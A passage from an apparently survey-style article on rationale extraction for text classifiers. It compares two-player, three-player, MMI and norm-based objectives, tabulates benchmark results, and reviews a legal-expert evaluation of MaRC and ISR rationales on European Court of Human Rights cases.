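In 2025, much of the same group took a different approach to the two-player method's incomplete rationales. *Breaking Free from MMI* attributes them to diminishing returns. Its example is "The food is very delicious, and I like it very much", where either half alone shows a positive opinion.

Suppose each half adds 4 to a logistic classifier's score for "positive". The probability of "positive" is then 0.5 with neither half, 0.982 with one and 0.9997 with both. The table compares three objectives in bits, with λ_gap = 1 and h = 0.5 for the three-player game:

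| What the selector keeps | Two-player loss (lower is better) | Remaining discrepancy (higher is better) | Three-player loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither half | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.50 |
| One half | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Both halves | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The two-player loss barely rewards the selector for adding the second half. MRD barely rewards it until it removes both halves, so if the length limit allows only one, MRD barely distinguishes that half from neutral text. The three-player loss rewards the selection of each half, which is an argument for keeping the rationale's prediction in the objective.

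*Breaking Free from MMI* instead trains the selector to maximize the length (norm) of the vector that the predictor's encoder computes from the rationale. The idea comes from research on detecting unfamiliar inputs. A trained network tends to produce long vectors for inputs with features it has learned to use, and short ones for other inputs. A vector can keep growing after the predicted probability has levelled off, so the selector may still receive a substantial reward for including the second half.

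The paper reports better rationales than the two-player method and several of its variants on four text datasets and one graph dataset. However, the objective does not use the complement, so it does not check whether the rationale leaves out evidence. The norm also measures whether the network can use a feature, and a network can learn to use text that merely correlates with the label.

### The three-player method as a baseline

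Later papers often include Yu and colleagues' method as a baseline called "3PLAYER", but few provide new evidence about it. Huang and colleagues, for example, took their baseline scores from earlier work instead of rerunning the methods.

*Invariant Rationalization* (2020), by the four researchers who introduced the three-player game, compared the two methods on three aspects of beer reviews. Each cell gives the F1 for the three aspects in the same order:

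| Target length | Two players | With complement predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.1, 20.3, 21.4 | 9.5, 32.6, 10.7 |
| 20 | 12.3, 34.3, 21.6 | 14.5, 35.8, 22.6 |
| 30 | 29.3, 48.0, 24.5 | 14.0, 39.7, 28.2 |

The complement predictor improved F1 in six of the nine comparisons, but the average fell from 24.4 to 23.1 because some losses were large. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* reports similarly mixed results. The two-player scores are far below the 43.5 to 60.0 that Liu and colleagues reported for beer reviews at a similar length. The data preparation may differ, but the gap suggests that implementation can matter more than adding a third player.

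*Invariant Rationalization* also inserted punctuation that correlated with the label. The two-player method selected this punctuation in 78% of test texts. The paper did not test the three-player method, arguing that it would "obviously fail" by selecting all the punctuation, since the complement predictor could otherwise use it. Whether the three-player method would select all of it depends on the margin.

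Brinner and Zarrieß provide a direct comparison with transformers. They wrote their own versions of both methods, using BERT for films and a BERT model pretrained on biomedical text for the abstracts. For the agreement scores, every method kept as many words as the annotators had marked in each text:

| Dataset and method | Classification F1 | Agreement with annotators (F1) | Comprehensiveness score |
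|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts, random words | n/a | 0.222 | 0.191 |
| Abstracts, two players | 0.753 | 0.270 | 0.367 |
| Abstracts, three players | 0.703 | 0.286 | 0.472 |
| Films, random words | n/a | 0.312 | 0.238 |
| Films, two players | 0.930 | 0.508 | 0.210 |
| Films, three players | 0.955 | 0.465 | 0.354 |

The complement predictor raised the comprehensiveness score on both datasets, as intended, including on films, where the two-player method had scored below random words. But agreement with annotators rose only slightly on abstracts and fell by four points on films, even though annotators had marked the film reviews extensively. A rationale can therefore become more comprehensive for a model without becoming more like a person's explanation.

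These figures need some caution because Brinner and Zarrieß chose which version of each model to test partly by its agreement with human annotations. The comprehensiveness scores also come from different predictors, trained on rationales rather than complements.

Pretrained transformers have not clearly made rationales better. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, MRD's F1 at 10% fell from 65.7 to 54.6 on beer appearance and from 68.1 to 55.1 on aroma when BERT replaced the GRUs. They report that some methods become highly sensitive to their settings when they use BERT. But *You Only Forward Once* (2023) found that its BERT version of the two-player method beat GRU-based methods on appearance and palate. Neither paper's BERT results include a complement predictor, so they can't show whether transformers make one more or less useful.

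### Legal experts' judgements

Agreement with marked words measures only indirectly whether a rationale helps a reader. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) asked a legal expert to judge rationales for cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Their classifier, a BERT model pretrained on legal text, predicted whether the Court had found a violation. They used 1,573 cases with a violation and 1,573 without, and the classifier's F1 was 0.77.

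They tested two methods that explain a trained classifier, MaRC and ISR. They changed MaRC to explain the predicted label instead of the true one. For each case, ISR tries several ways of scoring words and several passage lengths, then chooses the combination whose selected text changes the classifier's output most when removed. ISR therefore applies much the same idea as MRD to a fixed classifier.

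Namazov and colleagues normalized the sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores by the fall in probability when the program hides the whole text. Suppose the classifier gives "violation" a probability of 0.9 for the full text and 0.5 for a blank one, a fall of 0.4. If removing the rationale lowers the probability to 0.6, normalized comprehensiveness is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. If the rationale alone gives a probability of 0.7, it recovers half of the fall, so normalized sufficiency is 0.5. Higher is better for both:

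| Method | Normalized sufficiency | Normalized comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 |

MaRC did best on both measures, but the methods selected different amounts of text, and longer rationales tend to score higher. To control for length, Namazov and colleagues also removed fixed shares of the text and retrained the classifier, much as in a test of complement accuracy. In this test, ISR did better than MaRC, and a simple method based on attention weights did best.

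The human evaluation used ten cases in which the Court had found a violation, five about the right to a fair trial and five about private and family life. One expert, who knew the outcomes, read the facts of each case and selected the passages that supported the violation. A second expert received only the passages selected by the first expert, MaRC and ISR, 30 sets in total. The second expert judged whether each set supported a violation and whether it was enough to conclude that one had occurred.

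MaRC's rationales failed on both counts in seven of the ten cases, and ISR's failed on both in nine. The main complaint was that the passages were hard to understand. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based", and some stopped just before a key legal fact. The first expert had selected whole paragraphs or long continuous passages that kept the events in order. MaRC selected more text than the expert did (5,183 tokens over the ten cases, compared with 3,959), so a lack of text doesn't explain its failures.

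High comprehensiveness scores didn't make these rationales useful to a lawyer. But with only ten cases and one expert rating them, the difference between seven failures and nine could easily be chance. The study also doesn't isolate the effect of comprehensiveness, since the expert never compared more and less comprehensive rationales from the same method.

The failures may occur because the classifier relies on details that have little legal meaning, in which case a strange rationale accurately reflects a problem with the classifier. Or the classifier may use relevant facts that the extraction methods cut into unreadable pieces. Showing the expert the full sentence around each fragment would have helped to distinguish these two causes.
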